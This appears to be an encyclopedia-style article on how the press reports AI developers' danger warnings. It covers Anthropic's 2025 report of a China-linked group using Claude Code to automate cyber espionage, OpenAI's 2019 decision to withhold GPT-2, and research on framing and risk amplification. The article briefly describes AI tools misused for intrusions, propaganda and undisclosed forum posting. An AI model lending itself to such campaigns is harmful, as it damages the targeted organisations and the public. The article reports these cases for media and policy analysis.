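# Press coverage of dangerous AI models and its effect on public opinion

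## How does a laboratory's warning reach the public?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes warn that one of their own models is dangerous, or that somebody has already used it to do harm. Most such warnings concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models when their developers announce them. OpenAI issued an early and much-discussed warning in 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. A warning often comes in a capability announcement, which is a developer's public statement of what a new model can do. The announcement usually consists of a blog post, a technical paper and a briefing for reporters. Few people outside the field read the paper. Most hear of the danger through the news, and many see only a headline.

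Scholars study the effect of this coverage using content analysis (systematically coding many articles, by hand or with software, to measure what they contain), survey experiments (showing different texts to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers) and opinion polls. They also draw on older research, on elections and industrial hazards, about what happens to information as people pass it on.

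### From a finding to a senators' letter

In mid-September 2025, staff at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected suspicious activity and began to investigate. They concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to target about 30 organisations, and that the tool had done 80 to 90% of the work in the intrusions. The investigators knew their finding was limited, because they could describe only what the attackers did with Claude and because they worked for the company that sells it.

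Anthropic told the public about the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. An announcement adds significance to a finding. Anthropic put the word "first" in the title and opened by recalling its earlier argument that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity. It put the technical detail in a separate 13-page report.

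Before an announcement, companies often brief chosen reporters under an embargo, which means the reporters get the material early but agree not to publish before a set time. This gives them time to read it and call outside experts. It also lets the company decide who gets a head start and have many stories appear at once. Other reporters write in a hurry, partly from the announcement and partly from the stories of those who had longer.

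Articles on the espionage campaign kept several of the important qualifications. In Pakistan's Express Tribune, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reported that the attackers had breached only a few of their targets. The security news site SecureWorld noted in *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* that the campaign was not fully autonomous. Articles can also include information a company has no reason to volunteer, such as the doubts of outside specialists.

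The next step is the headline, which an editor often writes instead of the reporter. SecureWorld's headline was about what hackers had done, and The Express Tribune's was about growing fear. PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the claim to the company and then mentioned security critics' scepticism. All three are defensible summaries of the same event, but readers could not learn from any of them that most of the targets had escaped a breach.

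A link shared on social media typically shows only the headline, a picture and a sentence or two, and the sharer may add a comment. Readers who scroll past without opening the article fill in the rest from memory, including memories of films and earlier scares.

Politicians work from the same material. On the day of the announcement, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Senator Chris Murphy was warning about unregulated AI. Three weeks later, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director that hackers had successfully directed Claude "to autonomously conduct a sophisticated cyberattack campaign against 30 entities" (U.S. Senate letter, 2025). Their next sentence partly qualified this by quoting Anthropic's statement that the attack was "largely" executed without human intervention. But someone who read only the first sentence could easily believe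 that a machine acting alone had carried out 30 successful attacks.

These stages do not always happen in order. Senator Murphy responded within hours, long before public opinion could have formed, and his response then became a news story itself.

### Frames, agendas and amplification

Editors who write different headlines for the same event are framing it differently. In *Framing*, the standard account, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". What a story stresses suggests to readers what the problem is and who is responsible. A complete frame includes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy, though many texts include only some of these.

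The Decoder, an AI news site, reported at least two competing reactions to Anthropic's announcement. Murphy saw a dangerous technology that needed tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, objected to the warning itself. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out competitors who publish their models openly. The two men could disagree about whom to blame without disputing a date or a number.

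In a classic experiment that Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that wording alone can change people's choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the safe option would "save 200", 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 would die under the same option. Entman drew two cautions from this research that apply to AI stories. A frame in a text is not guaranteed to affect readers, because they bring ideas of their own. And a reporter who scatters a few opposing facts through a story has not challenged its frame, so quoting a sceptical expert in the ninth paragraph may do little to counter an alarming first paragraph.

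Agenda-setting is a different effect, in which the amount of coverage an issue gets influences how important people think it is, as distinct from what they think about it. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) reported the first well-known test of the idea. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis on issues in major news items and the voters' ranking of those issues was 0.967.

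That correlation compares voters as a group with the press as a group, over a handful of issues, and a war or a riot could have both worried voters and filled front pages. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations did not prove that press coverage influenced which issues voters thought important.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 freely accessible articles about AI, published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify and classify the harms they described. Among American outlets, those on the right gave most prominence to malicious actors and misuse, while those on the left gave most to socioeconomic and environmental risks. If agenda-setting works for AI as it seems to for elections, their audiences should come to rank the dangers differently,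 even where they agree about each one. The study did not measure audiences, so this effect remains a prediction.

The broadest of the three ideas is the social amplification of risk. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public alarm, while people stay calm about others, such as indoor radon, that experts take seriously. In their account, which borrows from communications theory, information about a risk travels through "amplification stations", including the scientist who presents the assessment, the news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some signals, weakens others, adds or deletes a few, and passes on what is in effect a new message. People then act on the message they receive, and their actions have consequences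 that others notice in turn. For example, when Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, and rival French producers lost sales too.

Kasperson and colleagues listed four properties of information that can amplify a risk: how much of it there is, how disputed it is, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. When experts disagree in public, onlookers may conclude that nobody understands the hazard, and those who already fear it are likely to fear it more. An editor who adds a dissenting scientist for balance may therefore not calm readers.

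AI is an unusually pure example because the alarm came before any disaster. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that the association of AI with risk became popular after the last quarter of 2014, mostly concerned threats to humanity's existence, and was driven by experts' public statements. These statements therefore triggered the concern about AI, whereas experts in a nuclear accident interpret an event that has already happened.

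However, amplification at one station need not carry through to the next. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, compared 56,468 South Korean news articles about generative AI with 68,393 reader comments on them. They judged that the media had amplified the risk but that the influence stayed largely within particular stations. The biggest topics in the articles were industrial, such as cloud services and semiconductors, while commenters focused on fake news, gaming regulation and their cryptocurrency losses. Commenters are a self-selected few, so their comments are a poor substitute for a poll, but the mismatch is a reason not to infer public opinion from news coverage. The framework's inventors also admitted that it describes how a perceived risk may grow or shrink as people communicate about it, but cannot yet predict which risks will.

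### Three dangers under one word

In a headline about AI, "dangerous" can refer to different things. Misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI model for fraud, hacking, propaganda or weapons, and the espionage campaign is an example of such misuse. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. These categories can overlap. For example, a faked video used in a scam is both misuse and an immediate harm.

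Criminal misuse, job loss and human extinction are worth treating as separate risks because the evidence for each is different. Investigators can examine a hacking campaign after the fact, and economists can count lost jobs, but nobody could study human extinction afterwards, so the case for existential risk has to rest on argument, forecasts and how present models behave in tests. The remedies also differ, since restricting access to a model may hinder criminals but does nothing for an illustrator who has lost work to it.

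Headlines merge the three because "AI risk" is short and fits them all. Readers may understand the phrase differently depending on where and when they encountered it. In Neri and Cozman's Twitter data, which end in 2018, it mostly meant existential risk. In the news articles that Allaham and colleagues collected a few years later, socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common category. Two people can therefore tell a pollster that they worry about the risks of AI and mean very different things.

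### Why the headline outweighs the article

Writers on this subject often report that 59% of links shared on Twitter are never clicked and that 75% of news links on Facebook are forwarded by people who have not read them. Both figures come from serious research, but most people who repeat the first one misunderstand it.

In *Social Clicks*, Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues (2016) tracked links to five news organisations (the BBC, CNN, Fox News, The New York Times and The Huffington Post) during one month of summer 2015, combining Twitter data with click counts from the link shortener bit.ly. They estimated that 59% of the distinct articles mentioned on Twitter received no clicks from there. The proportion in the raw sample was 22%, but they corrected it upward because their sampling method tended to miss articles that few people had shared. The unclicked articles were typically on niche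 subjects and made up only 15% of all shares.

The 59% figure does not mean that most people share news without reading it, because the data do not record whether the person who posted a link had read the story. The statistician Thomas Lumley made this point in *Read me first?* (2018), after the Newseum Institute, an American journalism organisation, tweeted that the majority of people "don't actually read an article before they share it". He also observed that many of the outlets that spread the claim seemed to have done so without reading the study.

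The same study has two figures that are more relevant to headlines. The links reached Twitter users' feeds up to 75 billion times and drew 9.6 million clicks, about one for every 7,800 potential views. Many of those views never happened, because followers are not always looking at their feeds. Even if only one in a hundred did, people who saw the post without opening the article would outnumber those who opened it by nearly 80 to one.

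The Facebook figure is closer to how people usually describe it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million links that users had posted publicly between 2017 and 2020, and found that about 75% of shares were made without a click on the link. This figure counts shares, which is what most people suppose the Twitter study did. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, people in the United States had shared each link more than 100 times, so the sample leaves out obscure stories. Political content at either extreme drew more shares without clicks than neutral content did.

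Facebook supplied aggregate data, processed to protect privacy, so the researchers could not follow any individual. Dolan (2024) pointed out in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content* that some sharers may already have known the material they passed on. "Shared without clicking" is therefore a safer description than "shared unread". The data in both studies also predate ChatGPT, and neither study is about AI.

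Together, these studies suggest that a large part of the audience sees the headline without reading the article, including many of the people who share the story. When the story is about a laboratory's warning, they miss the qualifications that a careful reporter puts in the fourth paragraph. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) also cites experiments in which headlines influenced what people remembered and inferred even when they read the whole text.

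### Accuracy, reporting and belief

Arguments about coverage of dangerous AI tend to conflate three questions: whether the warning was accurate, whether journalists reported it accurately, and whether it changed what anyone believes. In the espionage case, answering the first question requires the kind of technical evidence that the sceptical security specialists wanted about what the attackers did with Claude. To answer the second, one can compare the articles and headlines with Anthropic's report and look for omissions, such as the small number of breaches. The third requires surveys or experiments.

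Whether a warning is sound, whether the press reports it accurately and whether the public believes it are separate questions, and an answer to one is weak evidence about the others. A company can issue a sound warning that editors exaggerate and the public ignores, or a mistaken one that reporters convey accurately and millions of people believe. Kasperson and colleagues complicate the first question by denying that there is a "true" risk apart from the social experience of it. That may be right about how much a society should mind a hazard, but whether the attackers got into most of the 30 organisations is still a matter of fact.

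## What did OpenAI say about GPT-2, and what did the press report?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research group in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a sentence or two in the same style for a page. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one, citing the risk of misuse. By the next day newspapers were reporting that its creators thought it too dangerous to release. The episode has become a common example of AI hype, and people who retell it often attribute the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, though it does not appear in the announcement.

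### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict text. OpenAI trained it only to guess the next word from all the words before it. To produce an article, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI took the training text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that other users had rated well.

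OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that introduced GPT-2, included samples that startled many readers. In the best known, staff typed in two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued the news story for nine paragraphs, with quotations from an invented biologist. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had picked the samples by hand, that a good one took a few tries, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half the results were reasonable. The model sometimes described fires burning under water. It could also do tasks nobody had trained it for. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%.

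OpenAI published a technical paper, a smaller version of GPT-2 with less than a tenth of the parameters, and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It said people might use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language" in bulk. It listed four abuses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. OpenAI reported no case of anyone using GPT-2 in these ways. All four are risks of misuse, and OpenAI did not suggest that the program could do damage by itself.

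OpenAI also called both its decision to withhold the model and its public discussion of that decision an experiment, and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would only limit who had it at first and gain some time. OpenAI hoped AI researchers would use that time to discuss when to publish powerful models, a question that biologists and computer security specialists had long debated in their own fields. It promised to return to the matter in six months.

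OpenAI announced in the second paragraph of its post that it was withholding the model over fears of misuse. It admitted its uncertainty only near the end, after the samples, test scores and policy discussion, where a hurried reader could miss it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and Dario Amodei helped write the post, and both later co-founded Anthropic.

### How "too dangerous" entered the headlines

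The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the launch coverage. The Guardian's headline on 14 February was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". Tom Simonite's Wired article was headlined "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator*, on the developer news site Changelog, described that headline as Wired's interpretation of what OpenAI had said. There is probably no point in asking which headline came first, since both outlets had tried the model themselves, the early stories were under embargo, and the phrase is an obvious enough summary that two editors could have reached it independently.

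Headlines soon began to drop the qualifications. On 15 February The Independent ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, by Cockburn (2019), which is close to the Guardian's headline but omits "may be". Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) kept "may be" but put "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, which readers usually take to mean that somebody said it. The World Economic Forum's *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release* described OpenAI's researchers as "scared". Neither the Forum nor The Independent quoted anyone at OpenAI using the words in its headline. The Forum's only quotation from OpenAI's staff was from David Luan, the vice president of engineering, who had told Wired that someone with malicious intent might be able to generate high-quality fake news.

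OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model as a precaution. It did not know whether the model was dangerous, its stated concern was with large language models in general, and it had committed to a review within months. Headline writers could reasonably defend "too dangerous to release", since OpenAI did withhold the model because of dangers it foresaw, but the phrase implies a finding that OpenAI had not made. "OpenAI delays release of text generator while it studies misuse" would have been about as short as the Guardian's headline and more accurate.

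Many outlets did not use the phrase at all. The Verge's first headline was "OpenAI's new multitalented AI writes, translates, and slanders", and Vox's was "An AI helped us write this article". VentureBeat put the model's technical results in its headline. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, was mostly about a sample on stolen nuclear material and mentioned the decision to withhold the model only in the final paragraph. The Guardian, by contrast, published a column by Hannah Jane Parkinson entitled "AI can write just like me. Brace for the robot apocalypse". She was presumably joking, but a reader who saw only that headline would have come away with a different danger from the spammers and propagandists OpenAI had warned about.

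Over the following months, writers began to attribute the paraphrase to OpenAI itself. When OpenAI released the full model in November, The Verge reported that the company had published the AI "it said was too dangerous to share". The security company Sophos wrote that the creators had "initially deemed" the model too dangerous to release. In April 2026, a user of the technology forum Hacker News reposted an old Slate article about GPT-2 under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026), and a commenter grouped it with other "classic OpenAI moments". Sceptics of newer warnings tend to use the case in the same way.

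### The embargo

OpenAI arranged for the first stories to appear together. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, it emailed information to selected journalists under an embargo, a practice the site called "par for the course". The email included OpenAI's explanation of what it was withholding and why.

OpenAI had also let reporters use the full model. Wired entered "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got a political conspiracy theory. The Guardian entered the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This annoyed researchers outside OpenAI. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote on Twitter that no researchers he knew of "got to see the large model, but journalists did", and concluded that OpenAI had intentionally hyped the story.

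OpenAI had consulted some outsiders. Its announcement thanked several people for comments on drafts, including Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University. But people learn much less about a model from reading a draft than from testing it, and Gardner's complaint points to a practical problem with the coverage. The independent experts whom reporters could call during the embargo could comment on the paper and the samples, but they had not tried the model that worried OpenAI, so they were in a poor position to judge whether the worry was justified.

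Clark's explanation makes the choice look odder. BetaNews' *Fake news* quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to experiment to find out what the model could do, and that many people outside the organisation were "better at thinking what it can do maliciously". If so, those people would have been sensible early users. OpenAI did bring in outside specialists on extremism and disinformation later that year, after the headlines.

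The Next Web made a harsher charge, that OpenAI, "whether intentional or not", had manipulated the press. It argued that the email mixed a story about one model with a story about the ethics of publishing AI models in general, so reporters naturally applied the general fears to the particular model. This explains well how the confusion arose, but it is weaker evidence of manipulation. Every embargo is an attempt to manage coverage, so this one shows that OpenAI wanted attention but not whether it wanted this kind. The email contained the caveats, and journalists had time to read them. The Next Web conceded that most of the reporting was "quite deep" and that the headlines were the problem. It also wrongly told readers that OpenAI had trained the model on millions of Reddit posts. The training text came from the web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

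### The argument among researchers

Much of the anger had to do with OpenAI, despite its name, breaking the field's custom of openness and receiving worldwide publicity for it. Toby Shevlane, who followed the GPT-2 case in an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, observed that they routinely share the products of their research openly and are expected to do so.

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, was among the fiercest critics. She argued that OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-2 could do what it feared, called its conduct the "opposite of open", and accused it of using danger as clickbait. Yann LeCun, who would object to Anthropic's espionage warning six years later, joked that every new human can also generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. His underlying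 argument was that many people were already willing to write falsehoods. OpenAI would presumably have answered that it was worried about scale, since a program can produce in an hour what would take a room full of writers a week.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most careful case against OpenAI in a blog post that also appears on Zeus News. He accepted that the danger was real, and had thought the technology risky since 2015, when he trained a program to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He also found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were sincerely worried. But he considered GPT-2 a good, ordinary step forward of the sort that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding it would achieve. He suspected that OpenAI had deliberately orchestrated the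 coverage, and pointed to earlier occasions when it had used its blog to win attention for immature work.

Some readers disagreed with Lipton in the comments. One pointed out that OpenAI had already answered his question by saying it expected others to replicate the model and wanted to gain time. Lipton replied that trying to address a problem is different from answering it convincingly, and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious discussion. Another reader, who ran a communication research centre at Northwestern University and had published on machine learning decades earlier, had not known that programs could write such coherent passages. He suggested that specialists had forgotten how remarkable the results looked to everyone else.

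Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had already defended OpenAI with much the same argument. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed with the critics that the model was no great technical leap, but disagreed that it was therefore not news. He argued that the public cares more about surprise and consequences than about algorithms, and said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. He wrote that he had been warning about such models for some time, but hardly anyone outside the field had paid attention until OpenAI showed what one could do.

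Howard considered whether OpenAI should release the model and tried to estimate how much time a delay would gain. The earlier GPT had needed eight graphics processors for a month. A model ten times the size would need about 80, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each, for a total of about $50,000. He doubled this to allow for mistakes. At that cost, another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, and he thought this extra time was useful. He compared it to computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw is expected to let others prepare before publishing the details.

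But a government that wants to influence an election can easily afford $100,000, and Howard thought a foreign power was the most likely serious abuser. Withholding the model would keep it from small organisations and volunteers who might build defences, while doing little to stop a state. He was sure people would use the technology maliciously. He expected that releasing the model would make this happen sooner, and that keeping it secret would leave the victims less prepared. He said "Frankly, I don't know" about which was worse.

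Howard and Lipton agreed on most of the facts. Both thought that GPT-2 was a larger version of known technology, that others would soon have it, and that such programs posed a real risk. They disagreed about whether a demonstration that alerts people to the risk is worthwhile when the technology is not new to specialists, and about how far to trust OpenAI's motives. The first disagreement is partly about values. Neither man had much evidence about OpenAI's motives, and Lipton acknowledged that both sides might be partly right.

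The magazine The Gradient published pieces on both sides of the debate over release. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared the technology to Photoshop and argued that Photoshop had not destroyed society because everybody knew photographs could be faked. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that access to AI is not good in itself and questioned the Photoshop comparison. If knowing about fakes does protect people, frightening headlines about fake text may have done some good, however inaccurate they were about OpenAI.

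Clark defended the decision throughout. He told Anandkumar that OpenAI was worried about impersonation and fabricated news. Elsewhere on Twitter, he wrote that part of the idea was to have this conversation, including about how to assess risks that can only be tested by experiment and who should assess them. His colleagues faced their critics in a live TWIML panel, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*. The Next Web reported that they repeated there that the decision was an experiment in responsible disclosure. A writer at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged the resulting debate the most attention-grabbing discussion of AI governance in 2019.

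### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", which means publishing a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, while watching for misuse. The small model it had published in February became the first stage.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to all | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Four imagined kinds of misuse |
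| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a comparable model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million. It later put this down to a counting error, in notes to the code that RepoMind's *gpt-2* page reproduces.)

The replications came as quickly as Lipton and Howard had expected. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, described several. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to prove that it could be done, and put the computing cost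 at about $50,000, the same as Howard's basic estimate. Some companies and institutes copied OpenAI's caution instead. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of GROVER, a similar program they had designed to write and detect fake news, and the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2, after a person had removed the poor ones. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and wrote that such results made it more cautious. By November the Cornell team had tested more output without hand-picking it. On a ten-point credibility scale, the full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07.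 People who noticed mistakes often explained them away.

OpenAI now drew the opposite conclusion from the research, reasoning that releasing the full model would add little risk because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. That follows, but it also means each release made the next one easier to justify, however dangerous the models were.

A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gave GPT-2 further training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. GPT-2's text was also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Such high accuracy is needed because of the number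 of posts to be checked. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of genuine posts would flag 10,000 in every million.

OpenAI's staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of organising hate and disinformation. They saw people discuss misusing the model, but these people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues found no large-scale misuse, no sharing of clearly malicious code and only a few explicit public plans to misuse it. They warned that well-resourced groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

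Opinions of the staged release remained mixed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

### Was OpenAI right to worry?

OpenAI's November finding of no strong evidence of misuse does not prove that the alarm was false, though critics often treat it as proof. The finding covered the nine months before OpenAI released the full model, when the public had only smaller versions and a few copies. It could not show what would have happened if everyone had received the 1.5-billion-parameter model in February.

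The full GPT-2 model has been free to download since November 2019, and the widespread misuse that OpenAI feared did not follow. People used it to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run text adventure games. Some covert use may have escaped notice, but if GPT-2 had made disinformation dramatically easier, there should be more evidence of it.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-2 was not good enough. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from such a model without close human supervision. Another part is that disinformation was never limited by a shortage of text. In July 2019 the Harvard scholar Yochai Benkler, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019), argued that the most damaging fake news comes from political extremists and trolls and exploits subjects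 that already provoke hatred, such as immigration. He thought that generating false text in bulk would probably not affect most forms of disinformation, and for GPT-2 at least, he seems to have been right.

The warning has held up better as a forecast about the technology. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, trained a later open model on millions of posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and let it post there without revealing that it was an AI. Automated abuse of this kind was on OpenAI's list, and one person was able to carry it out. By 2025 Anthropic was reporting that state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to break into organisations. That was not on OpenAI's 2019 list, though OpenAI did say in the announcement that there could be uses it could not yet anticipate.

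Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision five years later. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right. Willison added that anyone could by then train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

OpenAI was right that language models would become tools for deception and abuse, and that researchers had given too little thought to what they published. But it had much less reason to single out GPT-2. Anyone with $50,000 to $100,000 and the necessary skill could build a similar model, and a government planning a disinformation campaign would have had both. Withholding GPT-2 did modest harm, mainly inconveniencing students, small companies and academics for nine months at most, and OpenAI had openly said that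 it might be making a mistake. The headlines made the decision seem more important than it was, both to critics and to admirers.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought, but in the same passage she described GPT-2's text as astoundingly humanlike.

### Did the coverage change what people believed?

The Next Web wrote that the public "likely still believes" that OpenAI made a text generator too dangerous to release, that misleading headlines had further skewed people's idea of what AI can do, and that such stories damage research, the credibility of the media and the views of politicians. It cited no survey, and neither did anyone else who made similar complaints at the time.

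No poll from 2019 seems to have asked people whether they had heard of GPT-2, what they thought it could do, or whether the news had made them more afraid of AI. The Cornell researchers surveyed the public that year, but they asked whether GPT-2's articles were credible, not what people had read about GPT-2. Neri and Cozman's Twitter study, which traced the spread of worries about AI, ends in 2018. The Next Web claimed that the coverage harmed public understanding, but this was never measured. Researchers would have had to question comparable groups before and after 14 February, which is no longer possible, or show different headlines to randomly chosen readers. The claim may still be true, since people who only scrolled past the Wired headline had no way of knowing about OpenAI's doubts.

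The only evidence that the coverage affected anybody is slight, and it suggests that stories about a dangerous text generator briefly gave some would-be abusers the idea of trying it. Solaiman and colleagues believed that people on the forums they monitored were discussing misuse because of the media attention after the launch. OpenAI inferred this from watching public websites, with no comparison group, and the interest faded within about three months.

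## How much AI coverage is about danger?

People who work on AI often complain that press coverage of it is almost entirely alarmist. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and argued that holding it could prevent public engagement on AI. To test the belief, they scored the emotional tone of news published between 1956 and 2018, and found no support for the claim that coverage of AI was negative.

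Other researchers' counts seem to conflict. In one recent sample of headlines, positive ones outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. In another study, a third of the AI articles in North American newspapers were negative. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. In one of the largest samples, nearly 40% of articles reported some harm from AI, and about 3% raised the prospect of human extinction or people losing control of AI.

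### What a content analysis measures

To measure how alarming AI news is, researchers must first decide which articles to count, because a search for "AI" returns far too many. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 48,201 articles from 12 news outlets with such a search, and had to deal with false hits such as Air India. They had a language model name three central topics of each article and kept only the 8,924 articles for which AI was one of them. This removed more than four in five articles. Keeping them would have made almost any kind of AI story, alarming or enthusiastic, look rare.

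Limiting a study to one subject can also skew its results. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, an analysis of news about medical uses, found that this coverage was mostly positive, and far more positive than reporting on AI in general.

The share of AI coverage counted as being about danger depends heavily on the wording of the coding scheme, the list of questions that coders answer about every article. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), three graduate students recorded each article's topics, the risks and benefits it mentioned, and the kinds of people it cited. In a test on 40 articles, their average agreement score was 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. Of the study's 399 articles, 190 (47.6%) mentioned at least one risk, but only 34 (8.5%) had a threat from AI as their main topic. Critics and defenders of the press could therefore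 each cite an accurate figure from the same study.

Researchers need a rule for when coders disagree. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid three online workers to label each paragraph with the hopes and fears it expressed, chosen from a list. They tested three rules on one fear, military uses of AI. When they accepted a label from a single worker, 19% of the labelled paragraphs didn't express the fear. When they required two workers to agree, every label was right, but they missed 41% of the genuine examples. When they required all three to agree, they missed 82%. They chose to accept a single worker's label because some fears were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to count. Their figures for particular fears are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

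Many studies use sentiment scoring, in which software rates a text as positive, negative or neutral. This is quick, but it measures a story's tone rather than its subject. The software may rate a dry report about criminals who clone voices to empty bank accounts as neutral, and a hopeful one about a program that spots tumours as negative because of words like "tumour". Fast and Horvitz asked their workers about optimism and pessimism instead, noting that traditional sentiment analysis does not capture them. Garvey and Maskal used Google's sentiment tool, so their result is good evidence that journalists did not write about AI in hostile language, but weaker evidence of how often they wrote about its dangers.

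### Before ChatGPT

For most of the period researchers have examined, newspapers treated AI as good news or business news. Fast and Horvitz searched the more than three million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, but the workers who labelled the paragraphs marked this fear only 231 times in 30 years. Worries about jobs also rose sharply towards the end of the period, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common.

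Fast and Horvitz found that several specific worries about AI had grown, but that optimistic articles continued to outnumber pessimistic ones. Some later writers nonetheless describe the study as showing that newspapers lost their enthusiasm. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes it as showing "a transition from largely optimistic coverage" to more critical reporting.

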